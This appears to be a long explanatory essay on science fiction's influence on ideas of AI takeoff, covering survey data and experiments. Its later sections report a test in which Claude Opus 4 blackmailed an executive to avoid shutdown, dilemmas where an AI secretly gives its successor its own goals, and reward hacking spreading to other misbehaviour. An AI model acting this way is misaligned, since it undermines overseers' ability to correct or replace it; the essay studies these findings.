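| Good | Vinge | The intelligence explosion | Stated by 1993, unclear before that |
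| Moravec | Vinge and Chalmers | Estimates of hardware, and the idea of an explosion | Stated by both |
| Vinge | Yudkowsky | The singularity | Stated by Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky | Chalmers | The word "singularity" | Stated by Chalmers |
| Good and Minsky | Clarke | How a machine might learn | Their names are in the novel |
| Clarke | Berners-Lee | The idea for the Web | Only repeated, and Berners-Lee denies it |

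### Robots in research papers

The documented cases all involve famous people. Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019) looked at ordinary researchers in *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, for 18 well-known film and television robots drawn from Carnegie Mellon University's Robot Hall of Fame and a list made by users of the Internet Movie Database.

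One study found 121 relevant mentions of 18 fictional robots in 102 publications from 1973 to 2017, or fewer than three a year. The robots were mentioned more often in philosophical papers than in technical ones. Most mentions were neutral or utopian in tone, so stories of machine takeover don't seem to feature much in what computer scientists publish.

Mentions in papers don't show how much the stories influenced researchers. A researcher who chose the field because of a film would have no reason to cite it in a paper about speech recognition, and someone proposing a household robot would naturally compare it to R2-D2 rather than the Terminator. The search also left out machines that appear only in books.

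### What company leaders say

The heads of AI companies openly use the language of these stories. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" and opened it by announcing that the takeoff has started. Lucas (2025) quotes the title phrase in *Pandora's Patch*, a *New Yorker* profile of Berners-Lee. Dario Amodei of Anthropic begins "The Adolescence of Technology", from January 2026, with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence.

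Both essays are first-hand evidence that Altman and Amodei find the language of science fiction useful for explaining what their companies are doing. They are much weaker evidence that fiction gave the two men their aims. By 2025 the word "singularity" was so common that Altman could have picked it up without reading Vinge, and Amodei may have only wanted a memorable opening.

### Is the singularity only a story?

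People who dismiss takeoff as science fiction can cite several links between the idea and the genre. Campbell wrote about machines building better machines 33 years before Good's paper, and Good associated the idea with science fiction. The novelist Vernor Vinge made the word "singularity" famous, and Yudkowsky first met the idea in Vinge's book. According to the Noahpinion blog post *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, other science fiction authors have mocked the singularity as a quasi-religious "rapture of the nerds" while using it in their own fiction.

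The other reading is that writers and researchers independently reached the same conclusion from the same argument. Good's argument is short enough that many people could have worked it out themselves, as Chalmers felt he had. The two groups also had similar training. Campbell and Clarke had studied physics, and Vinge was a mathematician. Butler got his argument from Darwin.

The documents fit the first reading better for the word, since Vinge clearly gave researchers the name. They fit the second better for the argument, because nobody has shown that Good needed a story to think of the loop, and most of what researchers demonstrably discussed with Vinge was his argument, in an essay and in emails.

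Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Someone who rejects the conclusion of Chalmers's version of the argument has to reject at least one of its premises, wherever Chalmers first read them. A proof that returns on self-improvement shrink quickly would badly damage the argument, whether or not Good read science fiction. Chalmers counted about seven of the 26 published commentaries on his article as wholeheartedly skeptical, and only three of those dealt with the argument in detail.

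An idea's origin does affect how much we should learn from its popularity. Someone might give a fast takeoff a 20% chance, then raise this to 40% on finding that many clever people expect one. If it turns out that these people all got the idea from exciting stories, and would have believed it whether or not it was true, their agreement is no evidence either way, and the estimate should go back to 20%. Lowering it to 2% would treat a novelist's description of something as evidence that it won't happen.

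The lone inventor, the single afternoon and the exact minute of awakening deserve more suspicion than other parts of the usual picture, because Good's argument doesn't mention them and writers had their own reasons for adding them. A researcher who expects any of them should be able to give a reason that doesn't depend on the films.

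## What surveys say the public expects

Few people have read Good's paper or Vinge's essay, so surveys are the best guide to what the public expects. Pollsters usually ask when advanced AI will arrive or whether it is dangerous. They seldom ask how long it will take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, so anyone interested in takeoff has to infer the public's view from answers to other questions.

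### A panel in 2026

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with good records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the American public. The institute weights the public group's answers to match the US population, but the group consists largely of keen participants in earlier research, who have probably thought about forecasting more than most people.

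One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a benchmark from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures the longest software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, with length measured in the hours a human expert would need. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The table gives the median forecasts. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming each date means the end of the year.

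| Group | Record at the end of 2026 | Year the record reaches 8 hours | Implied time per doubling after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | about 8 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | about 3 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | under 2 years |

The public's answers imply that the record would double in the last eight months of 2026 and then take about eight years to double again. Such a sudden slowdown is hard to explain, so people probably answered the two questions separately, without a rate of growth in mind. The record reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open, so it had already passed the public's forecast for the end of the year.

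The panel also rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. The public's average was 7.25, hardly higher than nine months earlier, and the experts' was 8.06. Most of the public therefore don't seem to expect anything like the takeoffs in fiction by 2040.

### Subtracting one date from another

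An earlier American survey gives nearly the opposite impression. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the 2023 supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a series run by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds. Between May and July 2023, the institute asked 1,099 US adults, in a sample balanced to match the census, when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would emerge. It deliberately left all three terms undefined.

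According to the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the median answers were 2 years for AGI, 5 for human-level AI and 5 for superintelligence. Takeoff starts at roughly human-level AI, so the obvious estimate of the takeoff that people expect is:

5 years − 5 years = 0 years

Starting from AGI instead gives 5 − 2 = 3 years. A zero could mean an afternoon, as in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, or several months, because people tend to answer such questions in whole years. It could also mean that people thought "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" were much the same thing.

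The subtraction is also mathematically flawed because the difference between two medians is not necessarily the median of the individual differences. An example with five imaginary respondents shows why.

| Respondent | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| E | 30 | 60 | 30 |
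| Median | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Both dates have a median of five years, as in the real survey, so subtracting one median from the other gives zero. But only C expects no gap, and the median gap is four years. Averages avoid this problem because the average gap always equals the difference between the average dates. But a single answer of "10,000 years" can outweigh all the others in an average, which is a worse problem.

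The published medians put an upper limit on the typical expected gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. At least half of those who gave a date for superintelligence put it no more than five years away, so they can't expect human-level AI to come more than five years before it, unless they think human-level AI already existed in 2023. If the same people gave dates for both, the median gap is at most about five years. That rules out a takeoff of decades as the typical expectation, but the medians don't show whether people expect it to take a day or four years.

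The two medians may cover different people, because each leaves out anyone who answered "never". Someone who expects human-level AI but no superintelligence expects no takeoff, and counts only towards the median for human-level AI. Leaving out the "never" answers also makes the public seem to expect superintelligence sooner than it does. If 30 people in every 100 say "never" and the other 70 have a median of five years, only about 35 of the 100 expect superintelligence within five years.

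### Words and tasks

The two American surveys are hard to reconcile. In 2023 the typical person who gave a date expected superintelligence by about 2028. In 2026 the median member of the public panel expected to wait until 2037 for an AI that could usually complete a day's programming, a task any superintelligence could do easily.

The surveys' wording probably matters more than their different samples or any shift in opinion over three years. The 2023 survey left respondents to decide what a term meant, while the 2026 panel described a task with a measurable result. In mid-2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, some people may have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean a slightly better chatbot, which would explain why they expected it three years before human-level AI. They could have taken "superintelligence" to mean anything from a machine that wins at chess to the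 god in *Answer*.

Hobbyist forecasters have similar trouble. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users, is unusual in asking directly how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In one 2026 snapshot, the combined answer of 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, with a range from about eight months to almost ten years. That would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. In the same snapshot, the forecast for the first weakly general AI was September 2027, which implies superintelligence around January 2030. But the forecast for the first "general AI system", which ought to come before superintelligence, was November 2030.

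The Sentience Institute had noticed the same oddity in December 2023, when the site's forecasts put superintelligence about four years before AGI. Each question has its own criteria and its own group of forecasters, so the answers need not agree. If even people who enjoy forecasting give inconsistent dates, little can be concluded from the gaps between the public's dates.

### Consciousness and control

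Pollsters studying views on the character of advanced AI ask more often about consciousness and danger. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the AIMS wave of November and December 2024, which again covered 1,099 US adults. When asked whether sentient robots or AIs already exist, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. Sentience here means roughly the capacity to have experiences such as pain and pleasure. Many stories treat machine sentience as the start of a takeover, and the 17% believed it had already happened. Their answers don't show whether they thought the machines became sentient on their own or were designed to be.

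The same researchers put the questions to 1,510 people recruited through the "representative sample" option on Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Only 11% of them thought sentient AIs existed, and 57% wanted to ban their development, compared with 66% in the main sample. That difference is larger than chance would normally produce. The Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and more used to AI, but adjusting for such differences did not reliably close the gaps between the samples. Academic studies that use Prolific may therefore understate how common these beliefs are.

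Questions about danger are sensitive to wording too. In the 2023 supplement, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. These add up to 108%, so some people apparently agreed with whatever they were shown. In the same supplement, 48% of those with an opinion agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". That figure is probably too high, because this question also asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. The statement also gives no timescale, so someone could agree with it while imagining either Skynet's single day of missiles or Butler's ages of growing dependence.

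Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, collected 14,866 responses to a questionnaire that accompanied his book about AI. He asked when, if ever, AI would outperform people at all intellectual tasks, whether people wanted superintelligence, and who should be in control if it arrived. Despite the large sample, the results may not represent the public, because people who seek out such a questionnaire are likely to have unusual views on all three questions. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. This doesn't show what they expected to happen, since people could want regulation whether they expected a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

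### What experts expect

AI researchers have been asked about speed more directly. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty.

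This wording avoids the subtraction altogether, because each person estimates the gap without having to name either date.

| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
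| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

Someone who gave both of the overall median answers would expect the probability of superintelligence to pass 50% at some point between two and thirty years after human-level AI. If the probability rises evenly over that period, it reaches 50% after about 19 years. That is far slower than nearly all the takeovers in fiction.

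The overall figures depend heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences, which attract researchers who take general AI seriously, supplied 42% of the answers and gave by far the highest probabilities. The most-cited authors put the chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years at no more than 50%.

The 10% covers any takeoff of up to two years, so the typical respondent must have given a takeoff in a single afternoon, as in the novels, a probability of at most 10%. Müller and Bostrom took the figure as a low probability for a "fast takeoff", though two years is far longer than Bostrom's own scale allows for a fast one.

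Some experts already took the risk of a machine takeover seriously in the early 1970s. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from around 1972. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The 2047 date for machines that outperform people at every task comes from its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that this was 13 years earlier than the date from the 2022 survey. Because the date moved that far between consecutive surveys, subtracting it from another date can't give an estimate of takeoff length accurate to a year or two.

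The next round, in 2024, covered both how fast progress is likely to be and when machines will reach human level. AI Impacts summarizes the results in the full title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner" refers to the date of arrival, and an earlier arrival does not imply faster improvement afterwards.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave later dates, but for a demanding definition of AGI. The system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as that person. The experts forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050.

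The 2050 date leaves out the possibility that AGI never arrives, just as the AIMS estimate leaves out people who answered "never". If that possibility is included, an expert with exactly these views, who also held the panel's 75% date of 2065, would give AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2057.

Averages hide a good deal of disagreement. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of hard mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. The choice of scenarios can also affect answers. A commenter on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the baseline scenario in one question to the institute's panel assumed very rapid progress, perhaps more than the panelists themselves would have forecast.

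*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about whether recursive improvement is possible, when it might come and how risky it would be. The study defines an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But if each doubling took less time than the one before, growth would be faster than exponential, so two researchers could both say they expect an explosion under this definition and have very different speeds in mind.

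Experts outside AI research may worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI "going rogue". Rainie and Anderson (2024), in *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*, canvassed 328 technology experts in late 2023, and a large share of those who wrote about their worries said human use of AI was their first concern. The sample was not random, so the answers can't represent experts in general.

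### Where people get their picture of AI

The 2023 AIMS supplement also included questions about science fiction. Pauketat and colleagues put these after the questions about risk and dates so that a reminder of *The Terminator* would not affect the earlier answers. Respondents tended to agree that reality matches science fiction.

The people who saw the closest match also saw slightly more risk, but the correlation was weak. They were moderately more inclined to trust AIs and to feel positive emotions towards them. If frightening films were the main influence, these people should have been clearly the most frightened. People who identified more strongly as science fiction fans also trusted AIs more, and were more in favor of legal protection for sentient ones.

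The correlation alone doesn't show which of several explanations is right. Science fiction may make people fond of AI, since many stories have likeable robots. People who already like technology may both watch science fiction and trust chatbots. Or people's views of AI may affect their views of science fiction, since somebody impressed by ChatGPT in 2023 could reasonably conclude that reality had caught up with the films.

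The 2024 wave asked people how often they read or watch material about robots and AI, and those who saw more of it tended to find AI less threatening. But the question combined stories, films and television with news, product descriptions, blogs and scientific papers, so someone who watches *Terminator 2* every month could give the same answer as an engineer who reads a monthly conference paper. The Sentience Institute lists science fiction and mass media among the causes of public concern. That is plausible, but neither of these questions can separate the effect of fiction from that of news.

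If a survey found that most people expect a takeoff lasting days, as in so many stories, only an experiment could isolate the stories' effect on that belief. People might have learned it from films, but they might equally have heard it from the heads of AI companies or inferred it from how quickly chatbots improved. Writers might also be giving audiences what they already believe.

The surveys don't show a clear public agreement to explain. The AIMS answers are compatible with a takeoff of days or of several years, and the 2026 panel's answers suggest that many people expect slow progress. Pollsters could learn much more by asking the public Müller and Bostrom's question, with both kinds of machine defined and a choice of days, months, years, decades or never. A second question could ask where people first came across the idea, though many, like Chalmers, would probably not remember.

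## Experiments on what stories do to people and to language models

Researchers can choose at random who gets a story and so test whether stories change what people think about AI, which surveys can't show. It helps to know first what mistake people might be making when they reason from a film.

Yudkowsky uses the term "generalization from fictional evidence" for treating a story as if it were an observed case. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003, and he developed the idea in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing people mentioned was the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They would ask whether a very smart AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened on another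 planet, though they didn't take the films for prophecies.

His argument has roughly four parts:

1. Authors choose events that make a good story. Bostrom's example is a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, which might be a likelier future than a heroic victory over robots but wouldn't be much fun to watch.
2. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a storyteller has to pick one. No hero carries a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%.
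3. The details then come as a package with a short name, so people ask whether the whole package will come true.
4. That question skips most of the work, which is finding out which possibilities deserve attention in the first place.

If each of the six questions for a story had four possible answers, there would be 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and *Terminator 2* would be one of them. Somebody who starts by asking "Will it be like *Terminator*?" has narrowed 4,096 possibilities to one without any evidence. Yudkowsky measures this narrowing in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. This example takes 12 bits, and he puts the scenario in *The Matrix* at about 100.

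Yudkowsky once made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence himself. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who has such a connection but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that the character did not exist. He allows that Vinge's decision to write the character this way might be weak evidence of what Vinge expected.

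One reply is that stories can widen the range of possibilities people consider. A reader who has only ever thought of robot armies might learn from "The Evitable Conflict" that people could lose control through economic dependence. The story can't show how likely that is, so the reader would need other evidence, such as how often managers overrule their software. Using fiction to suggest possibilities seems sound, though Yudkowsky worries that borrowed scenarios stop people from thinking up their own.

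It may be hard to add a possibility to the list without giving it too much weight. Details make a scenario more vivid but less probable. A story that depends on five events, each with an even chance given the ones before it, has about a 3% chance of happening.

It is unclear whether films would make people expect AI to gain power quickly or slowly. In the *Terminator* films, Skynet takes less than a day to gain decisive power, but the films are mostly about the long war afterwards. Yudkowsky thought *The Matrix* made people imagine a long struggle against marching robots when they should have been considering a superintelligence that wins at once.

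### Experiments with people

People pick up information from fiction, including false information. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes earlier experiments in which people read stories containing correct and incorrect information and used both to answer a quiz about the real world. Rapp and colleagues found that readers still used such information when it came from a fantastic setting, but relied on it less. This suggests that stories about AI could have a similar effect, though perhaps a weaker one than stories about ordinary life.

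Ed Finn argued in *The New York Times* that stories about killer robots lead to bad decisions about AI. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young answered him on Good Authority, a website about politics, with results from an experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They tested whether people became more hostile to autonomous weapons when the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked everyone which science fiction films and series they had seen, half of them before asking their views on the weapons and half afterwards.

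Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. Carpenter had earlier found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons didn't depend on whether the question included the campaign's name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. When people explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and the gap was larger when the film questions came first. They had chosen to watch it themselves, so their greater opposition could have some other cause. The effect of question order on fans is experimental evidence, but it comes from a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find a difference in one of them by chance.

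The lack of an overall effect is also weaker evidence than it looks. With about 500 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of around six percentage points, so a smaller effect might have gone unnoticed. More importantly, both halves had already seen the films, so they would have given the same answers even if *The Terminator* had permanently turned the whole country against robot weapons.

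Mara and Appel gave people a new story instead. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), 75 people met a humanlike robot called Telenoid after reading a short story about it, a leaflet of facts, or nothing. According to a summary on the research blog OnFiction (2015), those who had read the story found the robot more appealing and less eerie than the others did. The comparison with the leaflet suggests that the story had an effect that information alone didn't.

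Appel and colleagues tested the effects of a whole film. They recruited 65 people from introductory social science classes and dropped nine who had missed the second part or already knew one of the films. Of the remaining 56 people, 29 watched *Robot and Frank*, about an aging jewel thief who befriends his service robot, and 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists investigating a man who says he has built a time machine.

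Viewers of the robot film came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. People with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. These results held two weeks later. Only the assignment of viewers to films was random. Someone who already liked gadgets might have had a clear idea of robots and wanted one whichever film they saw, so the evidence that the film gave people a clearer idea is stronger than the evidence that a clearer idea made them feel connected or that feeling connected made them more willing to buy or use a robot.

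A sample of 56 can reliably detect only a fairly large direct effect, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would mean that the average viewer of the robot film scored higher than about 77% of the comparison group. Both the short story and the film had a robot that the researchers expected people to warm to, so neither experiment shows how *The Terminator* affects its audience.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to what many had assumed, the experiments showed no sign that the stories reduced people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it. A frightening film about AI might similarly make viewers more willing to support drastic measures without changing what they expect AI to do.

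### How to test beliefs about takeoff speed

None of these experiments measured beliefs about how quickly AI would improve, and all of them predate ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether a story changes beliefs about takeoff speed, but it would not be difficult to run one.

1. Write two versions of a very short story that differ only in how long the takeoff lasts. "Answer" would be a good model because people can read it in about a minute. In one version a single switch joins all the computers, and in the other engineers join them planet by planet over thirty years.
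2. Assign people at random to the fast version, the slow version, a story of the same length without AI, or a factual passage claiming that takeoff will be fast. Tell the readers of both AI stories that a computer chose their version at random.
3. Using Müller and Bostrom's definition of a human-level machine, ask how long the takeoff would last, and have each person divide 100 points among days, months, years, decades and never.
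4. Ask again two weeks later.

Everyone would see the same five answers, so the stories could not add a possibility that the other groups had missed. Because each reader would get a version at random, its speed would not be evidence of what anybody expects. If readers of the fast version still gave more points to "days" than readers of the slow one, they would be making the mistake that Yudkowsky described. Comparing the story readers with the group given the factual passage would show whether a story is more persuasive than a plain claim.

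The experiment would need a large sample. Suppose 20% of people who read the story without AI give most of their points to "days". Reliably detecting a rise to 25% would take about 1,100 people in each group, or 4,400 altogether, while a rise to 30% would take only about 300 in each. Even a large experiment would measure the effect of one more story on people who have already seen dozens, so it couldn't rule out an effect of growing up with such stories.

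### Training models on text about AI

Researchers have much more control over language models than over people, because they can decide everything a model reads. In *Wake*, Webmind gets some of its values from its reading, and something similar might happen to real AI systems. If much of the text about AI describes machines that betray people, a model addressed as an AI may predict betrayal and act accordingly. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that goes against the makers' intentions.

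*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with four small language models. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents, which described AIs behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

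The researchers then gave each model 4,174 dilemmas, telling it that it was an AI and offering a good option and a bad one. In one dilemma, an AI is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last column gives the results for the covered dilemmas after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be a safe and helpful assistant. For those results, the researchers also told the model in the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

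| What the model read | Covered questions | Other questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about good behavior had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions they didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The rise from 45% to 51% is small, it didn't extend to the other questions, and random choice would give 50%. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance variation between runs might explain the six-point rise, but it is very unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%.

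After post-training, the model given extra bad examples did better than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later. But bad examples did lasting harm when they came at the very end of the initial training. The model then chose the bad option on 73.5% of the covered questions, and still on about 43% after post-training.

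We can learn little about fiction in particular from most of these results. The filter targeted characters such as HAL but also removed news, research and ordinary discussion of AI, about 9% of the web text in all. The extra documents also included research papers and news articles alongside science fiction passages and film plots.

One smaller test used only stories. Some were public-domain books rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, gets an AI companion. Others were about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol. Neither set worked nearly as well as the targeted documents. When told to act as the virtuous being, models trained on the stories about it chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model. But the rest of their training data left out most text about AI, which lowers the rate by itself, so the stories may not have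 caused the difference.

The stories may have done worse because they devote many words to scenery and plot, and because their AIs seldom face a dangerous choice. The targeted documents also closely resembled the test. A fairer comparison would present the same dilemmas in both stories and articles, with the same number of words in each.

### Claude and the blackmail test

Researchers at Anthropic had more success with stories. In a 2025 test, they gave their model Claude Opus 4 control of the email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to take the model offline and implied that he was having an affair. The model then threatened to expose the affair. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% in scenarios that threatened the model's goals or existence.

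In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such behavior. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded it while training the model to be helpful and harmless. It might have spread from training in other skills. Or the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, might not have prepared the model to act on its own with tools such as email. They mainly blame the gap in safety training. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it based on what it had learned from its pretraining text.

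In a similar test, Claude behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a different name. That fits their explanation, since safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, but not how an AI with another name does.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on 14 million tokens of new stories in which AIs follow *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behavior it wants Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar tests, but training on them significantly reduced bad behavior. Training on a larger set of stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

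These stories may have worked better than those of Tice and colleagues because they were about an AI with the particular values Anthropic wanted, not just a pleasant companion. The models and tests also differed, so the results don't really conflict. Another remedy, possibly a better one, was to train the model to advise users about their own ethical dilemmas. This cut bad behavior on a set of three tests from 22% to about 1%, with only 3 million tokens.

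Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned to expect bad behavior from AIs through science fiction, but they didn't test this directly. In a public statement, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could also include news, forum arguments and papers on AI safety. Journalists often narrowed this to fiction, as in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

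The success of the new stories doesn't show that old ones caused the problem, because a model could learn good behavior from fiction after learning bad behavior somewhere else. The bad example needn't even have involved an AI. An ordinary thriller might include a secret affair, a looming threat and incriminating emails, and a human character in that situation would probably resort to blackmail too. To test whether science fiction was the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it, keeping all other text about AI in both.

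In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) accepts the explanation and compares AI developers to parents who spend all their time telling toddlers about humanity's worst decisions. He assumes that most stories about AI are negative, which doesn't fit Noessel's and Osawa's counts. Finn could still be right about the text models are trained on, since people may write far more about the *Terminator* films than about helpful robots.

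Text can also affect how far bad behavior spreads. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers, in which models that learned reward hacking went on to misbehave in other ways. Adding documents that broke the link between reward hacking and being bad prevented this. The same paper reports that Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger worries the problem may get much worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because existing text about such AIs seems far more negative.

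### Asking a model about HAL's decisions

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a model directly about decisions that machines make in fiction. They had a language model list 824 works, including 95 scientific books, recall the important choices that robots and AIs make in them, and turn each choice into a question with several possible actions. In one, HAL has to decide whether to let an astronaut back into the spaceship. People then judged 264 of the actions, from 51 questions, as acceptable or not.

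People approved of only 21.2% of the fictional machines' decisions. Answers from Google's Gemini model matched the human judgments 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% of the time when its prompt included rules that a model had derived from the stories. When the researchers added a prompt designed to provoke bad answers, agreement fell to 23.3% without the rules but only to 92.3% with them. Stories about badly behaved machines can therefore also help a model behave well, if they are turned into rules about what not to do.

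The 21.2% figure isn't a fair measure of how machines behave in fiction, because it comes from a few dozen dramatic moments that a language model picked out. The model also got some plots wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks to preserve life on the planet rather than to protect itself.

The results are compatible with those of the blackmail test, even setting aside that one study tested Gemini and the other Claude. Sermanet and colleagues gave their model a list of actions to judge, whereas Anthropic's model had to think of an action and carry it out. A model could correctly mark HAL's decision as wrong on a questionnaire and still act like HAL when it has to come up with the options itself.

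## Stories written as forecasts, compared with events

Kubrick and Clarke needed HAL to be frightening, but not necessarily realistic. A few writers of AI stories put realism first and try to describe how a takeoff would really happen. Some give dates, so that events can prove them wrong.

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, also develops such stories through its *AI Vignettes Project*. A writer drafts a short history of the future, others point out what is unrealistic, and the writer revises it until the objections subside. AI Impacts (2021) wanted to check that abstract claims, especially about human extinction, have at least one plausible concrete version. According to the invitation to a two-day workshop, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, the stories did not need literary merit and participants did not need realistic views, because the aim was to write down what people already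 had in mind and improve it.

Critics may make fewer complaints about a draft because it has become realistic, or because they share the writer's assumptions. The group also had no systematic way of choosing which futures to write about, so a recurring theme may only reflect who came to the workshop.

The vignettes belong to a larger collection, AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, which also includes mainstream entertainment. Readers can filter the collection by categories such as "fast takeoff" and "government project". Each story's rating combines its realism with how easy it is to read and whether it conveys a useful intuition, so a high rating doesn't mean the story is likely to come true.

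### One machine gets ahead

Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017), the book that his survey accompanied, with a story about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a company. The Omegas build Prometheus, an AI that is mediocre at most things but good at programming other AIs. They start it one Friday morning and let it redesign itself. At two that afternoon the fifth version astonishes them, and by nightfall they have a tenth, which they use to earn money from small online jobs.

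Prometheus then makes films and invents products, which the Omegas sell through front companies. They use the money to buy influence over news and politics until they effectively run the world. The redesign takes a day, but the rest takes far longer because it depends on customers and voters. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet for fear of losing control of it, so decisive power goes to the machine's owners.

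An obvious objection is that competitors would notice one company's sudden success and soon have something similar. Tegmark doesn't claim that events must follow the story, and later in the book he considers slower takeoffs in which many groups share power.

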